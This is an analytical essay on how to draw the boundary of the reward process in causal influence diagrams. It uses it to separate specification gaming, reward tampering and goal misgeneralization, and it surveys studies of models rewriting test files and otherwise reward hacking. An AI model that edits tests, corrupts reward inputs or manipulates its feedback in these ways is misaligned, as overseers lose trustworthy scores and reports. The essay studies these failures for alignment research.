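# Where the reward process ends in a causal model: candidate principles for drawing the boundary

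## Background: reward, causal diagrams and three names for one failure

An AI system that learns from a score sometimes finds a way to score well without doing the task its designers intended. Researchers have three main names for this failure. They call it "specification gaming" when they attribute it to a badly written task, "reward tampering" when they attribute it to a corrupted measurement, and "goal misgeneralization" when they think the system learned the wrong goal from good feedback. For many incidents, the choice of name depends on first deciding which parts of the setup belong to the task and which belong to the machinery that scores it. How to make that decision without being arbitrary is an open question in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend.

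### Reinforcement learning and the reward process

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A learner, called the agent, is in some situation (the state), does something (the action) and receives a number (the reward). Its rule for choosing actions in each state is its policy, and training changes the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, call everything outside the agent the environment. They include the computation of the reward in the environment, even when it physically happens inside the robot or animal that is learning, because the reward defines the agent's task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

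That rule separates the agent from its environment. It does not separate the task from the apparatus that measures how the task went, since both are inside the environment. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls that apparatus the reward process. It typically includes an implemented reward function, which is the program or trained model that computes the reward, and a way to collect the function's input data. It may also include a way for the user to update the function. Taken broadly, the reward process is everything that turns events in the world into the number a system trains on, such as sensors, tests, human raters and grading code. The reward boundary separates the variables of the reward process from the variables of the task.

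Everitt and colleagues also separate two rewards that textbooks usually treat as one. The observed reward is the number the agent receives. The intended reward is the number it would receive if the reward matched the designer's task. The reward in state S is R(S; Θ), where the parameter Θ fixes which reward function is in use. The observed reward uses the Θ of the implemented function, and the intended reward uses the Θ of the function the designer wanted. Designers expect the two rewards to agree only under certain "intended conditions", which they often leave unstated. One such condition is that the agent leaves the grading program alone.

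### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem that shows what can affect what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a graph of arrows, with no loops, that has three kinds of node. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, stand for what the agent chooses. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, stand for what the agent optimises, and no arrows lead out of them. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, stand for everything else. An arrow into a diamond or a circle means direct causal influence, while an arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it chooses. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way.

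*Agent Incentives* includes the example of a system that recommends posts. The posts are the decision, the user's clicks are the utility, and the user's opinions are a chance node. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also affect clicks indirectly, because they can shift the opinions that shape later clicking. The opinions are therefore on a directed path from the decision to the utility, and the system may have an instrumental control incentive, which is a reason to influence a variable because doing so raises the utility. The formal definition uses a counterfactual in which the posts stay the same but the user has the opinions that some other posts would have produced. If the number of clicks changes, posts affect clicks partly through opinions. The designers in the example would prefer the system not to increase clicks by changing opinions.

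In such a diagram, if no directed path runs through a variable, the agent cannot gain by influencing it. If a path does exist, the agent might gain but might not, because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another. A more important limit here is that the notation has shapes for decisions, utilities and chance events, but none for "part of the reward process". Whoever draws the diagram has to add that label on some other ground.

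### Gaming, tampering and misgeneralization

The usual definition of specification gaming, from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their cases, the designers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead. Nobody interfered with the measurement, and the height really was what the reward function specified.

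Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as improper influence on the reward process itself, and they explicitly exclude gaming. They distinguish two kinds. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the implemented reward function by making one of the intended conditions fail, for example by rewriting the function's source code. In input tampering, the agent corrupts the information that reaches the function, but not the function itself. Their hypothetical example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

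Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward has no flaw. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, apply the term to a model that behaves as though it pursues an unintended goal despite correct feedback in training. The model must also still be capable, in the new situation, of doing what the designers wanted. An agent that gets stuck or acts at random has failed to generalize, but it has not misgeneralized a goal. The definition is based only on which goal the behaviour is consistent with, not on desires or inner representations.

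The people who wrote these definitions treat them as overlapping. Krakovna and colleagues list reward tampering among the challenges to overcome in solving specification gaming. Three of them, Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt and Ramana Kumar, then co-wrote the 2021 paper that distinguishes tampering from gaming, but that paper still describes input tampering as a kind of gaming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

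"Reward hacking" is an even looser term. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses it broadly, listing specification gaming, reward tampering and goal misgeneralization among its synonyms and near-synonyms. The causal modellers Ward, Everitt and colleagues use it to mean optimising a misspecified objective and contrast it with misgeneralization. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses it more narrowly, requiring the exploit to target a reward or measurement mechanism and treating tampering as one of six categories.

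Other writers distinguish the terms by when the behaviour occurs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits that a model learns in training and studies "specification gaming" in deployment. A LessWrong forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, draws a related distinction between "misspecified-reward exploitation" and "task gaming". The first depends on both the model and the reward function that trained it, so nobody can diagnose it from behaviour alone. The second is cheating on a task that someone has set the model in words, whatever the cause. I think "reward hacking" is safe to use as a broad label for gaining reward, or a score that stands in for it, in unintended ways, but not as a diagnosis.

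### A coding agent and ten tests

Suppose a company trains an agent to write software. The agent types commands in a workspace that also holds a file of ten tests. When it finishes, a test runner produces a report, grading code turns the report into a score equal to the share of tests passed, and the training system logs that score and uses it to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its policy. The causal chain looks like this:

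commands → working program → test report → grader's score → logged number → weight update

The contents of the test file also affect the test report, and the grading code also affects the grader's score. In a causal influence diagram of a single attempt, the commands are the decision, the logged number is the utility, and the variables in between are chance nodes. The diagram leaves out the weight update because no arrow may leave a utility node. The update belongs to the training loop that runs one attempt after another.

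Assume that the ten original tests measure the task fairly. The agent's honest program passes six of them and earns 0.6. But the agent can write to the test file. If it rewrites the four failing tests so that any program would pass them, the report shows ten passes and the reward is 1.0. The program is no better, so the intended reward is still 0.6. In the diagram, the edit follows a second path, from the commands to the test file, then to the report, the score and the log. The test file therefore meets the graphical condition for an instrumental control incentive. The program, which lies on the honest path, meets it too, so the arrows alone don't distinguish the two.

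Now hold the edit fixed and vary the description.

If the test file counts as part of the environment, the agent's edit to it is specification gaming. The reward process then starts at the test runner, which ran the edited file and reported the results correctly. The designer went wrong by asking, in effect, for a state of the world in which the tests pass, which the agent produced.

If the test file counts as part of the reward process, the same edit is reward tampering, because the agent has altered a measuring instrument. The kind of tampering depends on what the implemented reward function includes. If it includes only the grading code, the test report is its input, and the doctored file makes that input misleading, so the edit is input tampering. If it also includes the ten tests, because they determine what earns reward, the edit is reward function tampering.

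The remaining label, goal misgeneralization, applies if the agent was trained differently. Suppose that during training the tests were correct and the agent had no permission to write to the test file. Passing the tests then required a working program, so the feedback was always right. The goals "write a working program" and "make the tests pass" fit that feedback equally well, and the model learned the second. After release, a score may still appear, but it no longer leads to a weight update. The agent now finds that it can write to the test file, and edits it. It is still able to write a working program, so its abilities generalized, but the goal it learned no longer leads it to use them as intended.

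A modeller can reclassify a failure from gaming to tampering, or the reverse, by moving the boundary of the reward process. Whether a failure counts as misgeneralization also depends on what happened in training. The boundary still has some bearing on this, because a modeller must decide what the training feedback consists of before calling it correct.

The example is realistic. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight frontier models programming problems with defective tests. The study counted 85 cases of reward hacking in 360 baseline runs, and 35 of those cases involved tampering with test files. It counts any change to the test files as reward hacking, even if the submitted solution is correct. The paper also calls the wider pattern "defect-driven specification gaming", so the same act receives three of the field's labels: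 tampering, reward hacking and specification gaming.

Other works classify it differently again. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, has one detector category for weakening an existing test file that is not among the hidden tests and another for "harness or environment tampering", which covers interference with how tests are selected, collected or checked. Wang and colleagues classify rewriting tests as "environment-level" exploitation, in the same class as reward tampering, and write that it breaks the classical boundary between agent and environment. The LessWrong post classifies overwriting test functions as task gaming. Some of these differences are only in vocabulary, but others reflect real differences in setup. A visible test file is a strong candidate for the reward process if it determines the whole grade, but a poor one if it has no effect on the grade.

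### The two ends of the reward process

The reward process has one boundary with the world, where the task ends and measurement begins, and another with the learner, where measurement ends and learning begins. In the coding example, the first is somewhere between the commands and the test report, and the second is somewhere between the grader's score and the changed weights.

People disagree less about the learner's end of the reward process. Training code has a definite step at which a number enters the weight update, and Sutton and Barto follow a rule that gives at least a working convention: anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside the agent. Some cases are still hard. If an agent overwrites its own reward log, for example, it is debatable whether its reward was the grader's score or the false entry, though it is hard to call the overwriting anything but tampering.

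Even ordinary cases are contested where the reward process meets the world. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into exploits of a flawed reward and exploits of an under-constrained environment, but calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because reward definitions and environmental constraints jointly specify a task. The line is harder to place when people are involved. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that can please its users by giving them useful directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Krakovna and colleagues see no clear distinction between the two, since the users' preferences are both what the system should serve and where its objective is stored. A human rater is similarly both part of the world the system acts on and the instrument that scores the system.

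There are five main ways to decide where the reward process ends. The first is to use the designer's intended causal model, so that tampering means breaking a mechanism the designer was relying on. The second is to put the boundary at the limit of what the agent can influence, which depends on its permissions and capabilities. The third is to base it on what the trained system's learned goal refers to, whether that is working software, passing tests or the logged number. The fourth, which engineers may prefer, is to put it where a remedy would work, by asking whether rewriting the task or securing the measurement would stop the behaviour. The fifth is to treat the boundary as relative to a frame, with no single correct answer. A frame is a modeller's choice of variables and of where to cut the model, and the modeller may choose it to suit the purpose.

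## The boundary as the designer's intended causal model

Anyone who builds a reward process relies on some things staying as they are. A company that scores a coding agent with ten tests expects the file to still hold those ten tests at the end of a run, and the test runner to report the results accurately. One way to draw the reward boundary is to include every variable the designer was relying on to turn the agent's work into a score.

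Everitt and colleagues state this view most precisely. An agent tampers with its reward function when it makes one of the intended conditions fail. The function may be wrong at first, as long as the user expects it to become correct under those conditions. They formalize the intended conditions as a set of state-action pairs. Given this set, an observer can check an agent's steps against it without any theory of what the agent wants or believes.

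Their definition of input tampering follows the same pattern. A reward function seldom has direct access to the world. It receives an input such as a camera image or a test report, and the designer assumes that this input varies in some regular way with the features of the world that matter for the task. The designer also expects this relationship to shift a little, as when a robot shares its camera with the reward function and changes the input by turning its head. The agent tampers with the input when it pushes the relationship outside the range the designer intended.

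### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with a gridworld, a toy environment laid out in squares. The agent can push one diamond and two rocks around, and the designer wants the diamond in a goal area and no rocks there. Two floor tiles hold the parameters of the implemented reward function, one for diamonds and one for rocks. Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and it flips when the agent stands on its tile. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, the parameters take their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start they are the wrong way round, so rocks pay and diamonds cost. The observed reward at time step t is

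R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in goal area)

The intended reward uses the same formula with the parameters fixed at +1 and −1. The intended conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles. The table lists the reward per step for three courses of action once the objects are in place.

| What the agent does | Θ_diamond | Θ_rock | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
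|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then delivers the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both parameters to +1 and delivers everything | +1 | +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises observed reward, so its best plan is to set both parameters to +1 and push everything into the goal area. It then receives 3 per step for a state whose intended reward is −1. The behaviour the designer intended would have given it 1.

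The example shows why the definition needs the designer's assumptions. If tampering meant any action that changes the reward function, the well-behaved agent would count as tampering, because walking to the user causes both parameters to flip. It changes more than the agent that earns 3, which needs only one flip, from −1 to +1 on the diamond tile. The agent that avoids the user would not count as tampering, because it flips nothing, even though it leaves a faulty reward function in place by avoiding the correction. The intended conditions classify the agents as most people would want, because they specify how the reward function is supposed to change.

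An earlier version of the gridworld illustrates the same point. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, borrowed its mechanics from Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which some of the rules are written in words on the playing field and the player changes them by pushing the words around. This is a normal move in the puzzle game, but an agent in the gridworld that pushes the reward word so that rocks are rewarded instead of diamonds is tampering, because the user wanted diamonds. The post describes the causal path through the reward function as "the path we don't want the agent to use", and only the designer's wishes make that path illegitimate.

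### Moving the parameters into the state

The two floor tiles count as a reward function only because somebody has described them that way. Let S be the positions of the agent and the objects, and Θ the two parameters. We can combine them into a larger state, S′ = (S, Θ), with a new reward function, R′(S′) = R(S; Θ). The probability of reaching a particular new S′ is the probability of the new positions multiplied by the probability of the new parameter values, each given the old state and the action. These probabilities and the rewards are the same as before. For example, R′ is 3 when both parameters are +1 and all three objects are in the goal area. Every policy therefore receives the same reward under both descriptions, and the best policy still delivers every object.

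In the new description, the reward function R′ is fixed, so the agent can't alter it. The two tiles are ordinary switches that set the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An agent that flips a switch and then delivers rocks is engaging in specification gaming, because it has found a state that gives more reward than the designer would have wanted.

A modeller can also move the boundary the other way. The formula multiplies each parameter by a count of objects, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so a perverse modeller could call the counts the parameters and the tile values the state of the world. Pushing a rock into the goal area would then count as changing the reward function.

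Everitt and colleagues accept that this kind of tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP", because their definition depends on the intended conditions and on interpreting part of the environment as an implemented reward function. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function, and has no component for recording what anyone was relying on.

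The argument does less damage than it may seem to, because the gap between 3 and −1 survives the redescription. A designer can compute the intended reward from S′ just as well as from S, so only the label for the failure has changed. Many sound distinctions also disappear when the description is bare enough. A complete physical record of a shop would show people carrying goods out, but not which of them were thieves, because ownership is not a physical property. Few people conclude from this that theft is arbitrary, but they do accept that it is only as clear as the property rights behind it. Similarly, on this view, the reward boundary can be only as clear as the designer's assumptions.

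### A picture in front of the camera

Input tampering has to be defined by the features relevant to the task, so somebody has to say what the task is. Everitt and colleagues explain why it can't be defined physically, as disturbing the lawful relationship between a camera and the scene before it. Suppose the agent holds a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. This changes the camera's relationship to the diamonds, but not its relationship to the full state of the world, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it.

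In Everitt and colleagues' second gridworld, the agent and the reward function both see only four squares, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain tile. Everitt and colleagues compare this to taping a little picture to the camera lens. The plan that gets the most reward is to cover all four squares with fake diamonds and then go to the goal area.

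*AI Finds A Way* describes a real experiment from 2017 in which something close to this happened. People watched video of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was behaving as though it had grasped an object. They saw the scene from only one angle, and the system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it looked like a grasp. The camera worked perfectly, but it was wrong to assume that a hand that looks closed around an object is holding it. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

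It is easier to draw a line inside the reward process, between the reward function and its input. An implemented reward function takes a definite string of bits as input, and engineers can run it on any string they like. The relationship between the world and that input starts from a whole state of the world, and nobody can query it as freely. Everitt and colleagues treat this as the main difference between tampering with the function and tampering with its input. It gives a designer a good technical reason to separate the two, but it does not show where the input stops and the task begins.

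### Where the designer's intentions give out

The view works best when the designer has thought about the case. Often the designer has not said enough, and sometimes the designer has not thought about the case at all. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as a lossy projection of what the user has in mind. The lost information includes requirements the user never stated, constraints the user took for granted, and alternatives the user rejected without recording them. In each case, there is still a fact about what the user wanted that someone could find out by asking.

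The boundary is harder to draw in a case that nobody has considered. Suppose that one of the coding agent's ten tests passes only if the output contradicts the written requirements, and the agent corrects the test. The agent has tampered if the company's intended condition was "the agent leaves the test file alone", but it has restored the intended condition if that condition was "the tests check the written requirements". In every case the company had imagined, the two conditions were either both met or both broken, so the company had no reason to choose between them, and there may be no fact about which one it intended.

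Surprise is no guide either, because designers welcome some surprises. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line, though by convention the move belongs on the third or fourth. Commentators thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. The boat-racing agent in the game CoastRunners also surprised its designers. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. *AI Finds A Way* quotes the researchers as saying they had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. It is fairly easy to explain why only the first surprise was welcome, since AlphaGo was meant to win and the points in CoastRunners were a proxy for finishing the race. But the researchers stated their assumption about the boat race after watching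 it fail.

A general weakness of this principle is that designers can say any unwelcome result violated a condition they intended but never stated. *AI Finds A Way* describes repairs to a training environment as enforcing constraints "previously left implicit", and in many cases that must be right, since nobody writes down that a racing boat should not go round in circles. But if designers may add intended conditions after seeing the behaviour, no behaviour can ever show that they simply specified the wrong thing, and "tampering" comes to mean influence that somebody regrets.

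Designers can guard against this by committing in advance. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly catalogued gaming after discovering it, and describes an environment that fixes the gap between the proxy and the real objective from the outset. The rocks-and-diamonds world is similar, since its two conditions are part of its definition. In such settings, the intended-model view gives clear verdicts that anyone can check. For everything else, a reasonable rule would be to count only the conditions that the designer had recorded, or would have agreed to if asked before the run, though deciding what the designer would have agreed to still takes judgement.

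### More than one designer

So far the designer has been one person with one set of wishes. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a forerunner of the 2021 paper, Everitt and Hutter (2018) allow that the designer might be a single human, a country or an organisation. For simplicity, they give the designer a single true utility function, a formula that ranks every possible course of events. The members of a country or an organisation rarely agree enough to share one such function. The same is true of the teams behind a modern training run, where one group may write the task and another the grader.

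One team can write down two different boundaries for the same task. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents data-modelling problems, each with a tempting shortcut. One problem had no real pattern to find, because coin flips had determined the correct labels. The written instructions forbade agents to use the test labels except through the official evaluator, but agents often read them anyway and used them to compare candidate models. Yet the AI judges' prompt stressed that reading the labels was not in itself reward hacking, provided that the submitted solution did not incorporate the leak and performed near chance on fresh data. An agent could therefore break the written instructions without counting as a reward hacker. The two judges also agreed least on this problem, scoring 0.52 against 0.87 across the whole benchmark, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement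 and 0 is what chance would produce. Their disagreement suggests that the line was less clear here, though the conflicting documents may not be the cause.

People with a stake in an AI system sometimes want opposite things from it. In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Armstrong (2019) imagines an AI that earns reward when a human tester presses a button to approve its behaviour, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading, an older term for an agent's taking control of its own reward signal. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector whom the developers want to be rid of, the AI has done what they wanted, with the same software and the same behaviour. Armstrong concludes that wireheading exists only relative to somebody's goal. The inspector's employers would presumably disagree with the developers about the incident, so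 the intended-model view needs a further principle to determine whose causal model counts.

In a follow-up post, *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong tries to add a more physical criterion. An agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of moving towards the goal that the channel is meant to measure, where "narrow" means much smaller than the thing measured. For example, a weather-controlling AI tasked with raising air pressure is wireheading if it builds a small pressurised dome around every barometer. Armstrong does not count filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide as wireheading because, though terrible, it is on the same scale as the AI's goal.

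Relative size is a fact about the world, so using it makes the boundary depend less on the designer's intentions. They still matter, because somebody must have meant the barometers to measure the weather. There is also no sharp threshold, since the domes could grow and merge until one covered the planet, and Armstrong accepts that some cases along the way will be ambiguous. A commenter on the post objects that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. If so, the ambiguous cases might rarely come up, but this is a claim about which goals AI systems will have and doesn't settle where the boundary lies.

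### Recovering unstated intentions

Defenders of the view can reply that an assumption can be unstated without being arbitrary. People often rely on implicit conditions, and others can usually work them out. A designer can also go through awkward cases before training starts and say which would count as cheating. Evaluators already use a similar standard. In November 2025 NIST, the US government's standards institute, explained that when it judges whether an AI evaluation measures what it should, it counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent. The solution need not break an explicit rule, and it doesn't matter whether the model understood, or should have understood, what was expected.

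Language models offer another way to recover a designer's intentions. If a model can predict how designers would judge a case they never listed, the intended conditions are at least public enough for an outsider to reconstruct. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested this directly in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They gave language models text versions of classic safety gridworlds without telling them the objective, and used a hidden score to measure how well the models did what the designer wanted. In one gridworld, a boat race, the agent should complete laps but can also collect reward by stepping back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking inferred the task from the layout and completed laps, with a hidden score of 48.42. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.06. Its score rose to 21.96 when it was told to complete laps, so it had not been acting on the designer's aim until someone stated it. At least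 one model could therefore recover an unstated intention in a very simple world.

However, good behaviour does not prove that a model has understood. In another of these environments, the hidden score rewards an agent for not resisting interruption, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking again did very well. But Çağatan and Zhao read through its runs and found that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked straight into it.

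Other studies looked at what models write while they are cheating. Prasad and colleagues had an AI judge examine the runs that both of their main judges had classed as reward hacking. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in between 88.4% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 100% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of these runs. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed none in 47.1% of its 34 runs. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules of a game and dismiss legitimate moves before breaking those rules.

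In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often a model reward hacked under different prompts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. With the original prompt, 80% of runs involved reward hacking. When METR asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had likely intended, the rate was 95%. Asking it not to cheat left the rate at 80%, and asking it not to reward hack lowered it to 70%. Rogero does not give the number of runs, so the rise to 95% may be noise, but appealing to the designer's intentions did not solve the problem. The result does not show whether the model misjudged those intentions or recognised them and reward hacked anyway. Using a model as evidence of what a designer meant therefore requires asking for its judgement rather than inferring it from its behaviour.

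The evidence from written reasoning is mixed. Among models that expose their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploit episodes, but the models often presented the exploit as ordinary good sense. One agent noticed a folder of metadata beside some large log files and reasoned that checking it first would be more efficient than scanning the logs. Many human programmers would do the same. Models that are aware of a shortcut also don't always recognize it as wrong. In BAITBENCH, DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in about 78% of its reward-hacking runs.

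Models seem to report designers' intentions best where those intentions are clear, as with a deliberately planted shortcut or the written rules of a game. The defective test in the coding agent's workspace is a different case. A model might predict that the company would want the agent to report the defect and leave the file alone, and the company might well agree when asked. The company could then enforce that condition in the next run, but its agreement would not show that an agent which corrected the test last week had broken any condition.

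## The boundary as the limit of what the agent can influence

A second way to draw the reward boundary is based on what the agent can influence rather than what its designer intended. It is usually easier to find out whether an agent can change a file than what its designer would have thought of the change. This approach usually starts from Sutton and Barto's rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside the agent, including a robot's own motors and sensors. The rule concerns control, not knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward depends on its actions, much as a person may know how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

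Sutton and Barto let the modeller place the line between agent and environment differently for different purposes. A modeller could use the same idea to draw a line within the environment. The reward process would then consist of the scoring machinery that the agent cannot alter, and everything the agent can alter would belong to the task. A test file in the coding agent's own workspace would be part of the task environment, while one on a locked server would be part of the reward process.

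This boundary looks objective because engineers can test it by intervention. They can log in with the agent's permissions, try to write to the test file, and check whether its contents have changed. In causal terms, they hold every background factor fixed, change only the agent's decision, and see whether the variable takes a different value. Engineers who disagree about what the company wanted would still get the same result. One successful edit proves that the agent can reach the file, but a failed edit doesn't rule that out, because other commands might work.

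Applied literally, the rule also makes reward tampering impossible by definition. An agent can tamper only with something it can alter, and the rule excludes anything the agent can alter from the reward process, so every edit to a test file would count as specification gaming. Sutton and Barto avoid this result because, for rewards, their rule is partly a requirement that the agent not be able to change the reward computation at will. Engineers can discover by intervention that a system violates this requirement, but not which machinery the requirement covers. Later researchers have kept the idea of influence but narrowed what it applies to.

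### Being able to influence and having a reason to

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if it can influence the variable and has a reason to. Agents can influence many things without having a reason to. For example, the coding agent could rename a folder of old notes, but this wouldn't affect its score. Other variables matter to an agent, but it can't influence them. A recommender system would gain if it could choose the opinions its users held before it showed them anything, but it can't.

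In symbols, the counterfactual test that Everitt and colleagues use in *Agent Incentives* works as follows. Let U be the agent's utility, and let X_d be the value that a variable X would take if the agent made decision d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy and given what the agent knows when it chooses, some decision d makes these two expected values differ:

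E[U, with X replaced by X_d] ≠ E[U]

In the coding example, the optimal policy writes the honest program, edits the test file and scores 1.0. If the file were returned to the state it would have been in without the edit, and everything else stayed the same, the score would fall to 0.6. Because the two scores differ, the agent has an incentive to influence the file.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The path is necessary because, without it, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so replacing X with X_d changes nothing.

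The converse is weaker than it sounds, because a diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with those arrows contains it, and others may not. Suppose the coding agent's permissions let it change only the comments in the test file. The agent's commands still affect the file, and the score still depends on the file, so both arrows stay in the diagram. But comments never change a test result, so the agent gains nothing by editing the file. A modeller who sees only the arrows cannot distinguish this workspace from one in which the agent can rewrite the tests.

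The definition also covers incentives to preserve a variable as well as incentives to change it. Suppose the grading code gives zero to any run that changes the test file. The best policy now leaves the file alone and earns 0.6, and substituting an edited file would lower the score to 0. The two values differ again, so the agent still has an instrumental control incentive on the file, this time to keep it intact. Such an incentive shows that a variable matters to the agent, but not that the agent will misuse it. That is enough for finding the points of influence that need extra protection, which is the use Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) had in mind in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*.

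### Influence over which reward function applies

Some agents learn their reward function while acting on it, for instance by asking people what they want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea of influence to that learning process rather than to the reward itself. An agent's actions may change how much reward it receives, but they should not be able to change which function determines that reward.

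They define two properties. A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle which reward function is right, or how probable each one is, and the agent's experience serves only as evidence about those facts. In symbols, with R for a reward function, h for the agent's complete history of actions and observations, and μ for a possible environment:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

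A learning process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy does not change the reward function it can expect to end up with. This is a weaker condition, since the agent may still affect the outcome in particular cases as long as the effects cancel out on average.

The running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. The child's beliefs about the parents determine which properties the reward process has.

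| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the first case, the right answer exists before the child asks. In the second, the parents disagree half the time, and then the child's choice of parent decides the career, although the child cannot tell in advance which career each choice will lead to. In the third, the child chooses the career. The child would ask the mother even if doing so reduced the reward by 1 under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

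Unriggable processes can also go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin flip decides its colour, and its reward is for winning with that colour. Before the flip, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other colour wins instead. Each of the two reward functions still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent then earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

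An agent can also exploit a learning process by avoiding it. In a small gridworld version of the career example, both parents were certain to say "doctor", but the agent treated the two careers as equally likely until it asked. It therefore went for the banker's money without asking. It valued this at 4.9, but under the doctor's reward function it scored −0.1. An agent that treated the mother's answer as settled, whether or not it had asked her, scored 0.9.

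This work distinguishes being able to reach the place where the reward function is recorded from being able to influence the reward process, which the simple reachability test treats as the same. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function somebody will write in an envelope in an hour's time. It can write one itself, so the process is riggable. Now change the instruction to the reward function that somebody would have written if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still reach the envelope, but anything it writes there is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained, so the process is uninfluenceable.

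However, the properties depend on the modeller's description. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process and its possible reward functions can be combined into one reward function over complete histories. In the third case in the table, this combined function gives a reward of 10 for the history "asked the mother, heard banker" and 1 for "asked the father, heard doctor". The child behaves exactly the same, but the combined function is fixed, so there is no learning left to rig. They point out that nobody can deduce from the combined function whether the original process was riggable. The same thing happened in the rocks-and-diamonds world when the two floor tiles became part of the state.

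The properties are also hard to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues expect any learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. So designers who want to be able to correct an agent's reward function must usually accept that the agent will have some influence on the correction.

### Feedback that an agent can push around

Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that no action can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform without such a channel. All feedback passes through registers, which are physical objects in a simulated three-dimensional world. The main kind of register is a pair of blocks that stores a number as the distance between them along one axis.

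Suppose the base block is at position 0 and the system stores a reward of 1 by placing the second block at position 1. If the agent pushes the second block to position 6, it reads a reward of 6, but only until the next reward arrives and the system repositions the block. If the agent instead pushes the base block to −5, every later reading is 5 too high, because the system still places the second block relative to the base block's original position.

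The mathematical counterpart of the platform is the Corrupt Feedback Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action and may also send a query K_t to a feedback provider. The provider's true feedback is D_{t+1} = δ(S_t, K_t), where S_t is the state and δ is a feedback function that the agent's designer chooses. What the agent observes is

c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})

where c is the corruption function, which represents whatever the world does to the feedback on its way to the agent. A separate true reward, which the agent never sees, serves only to evaluate it.

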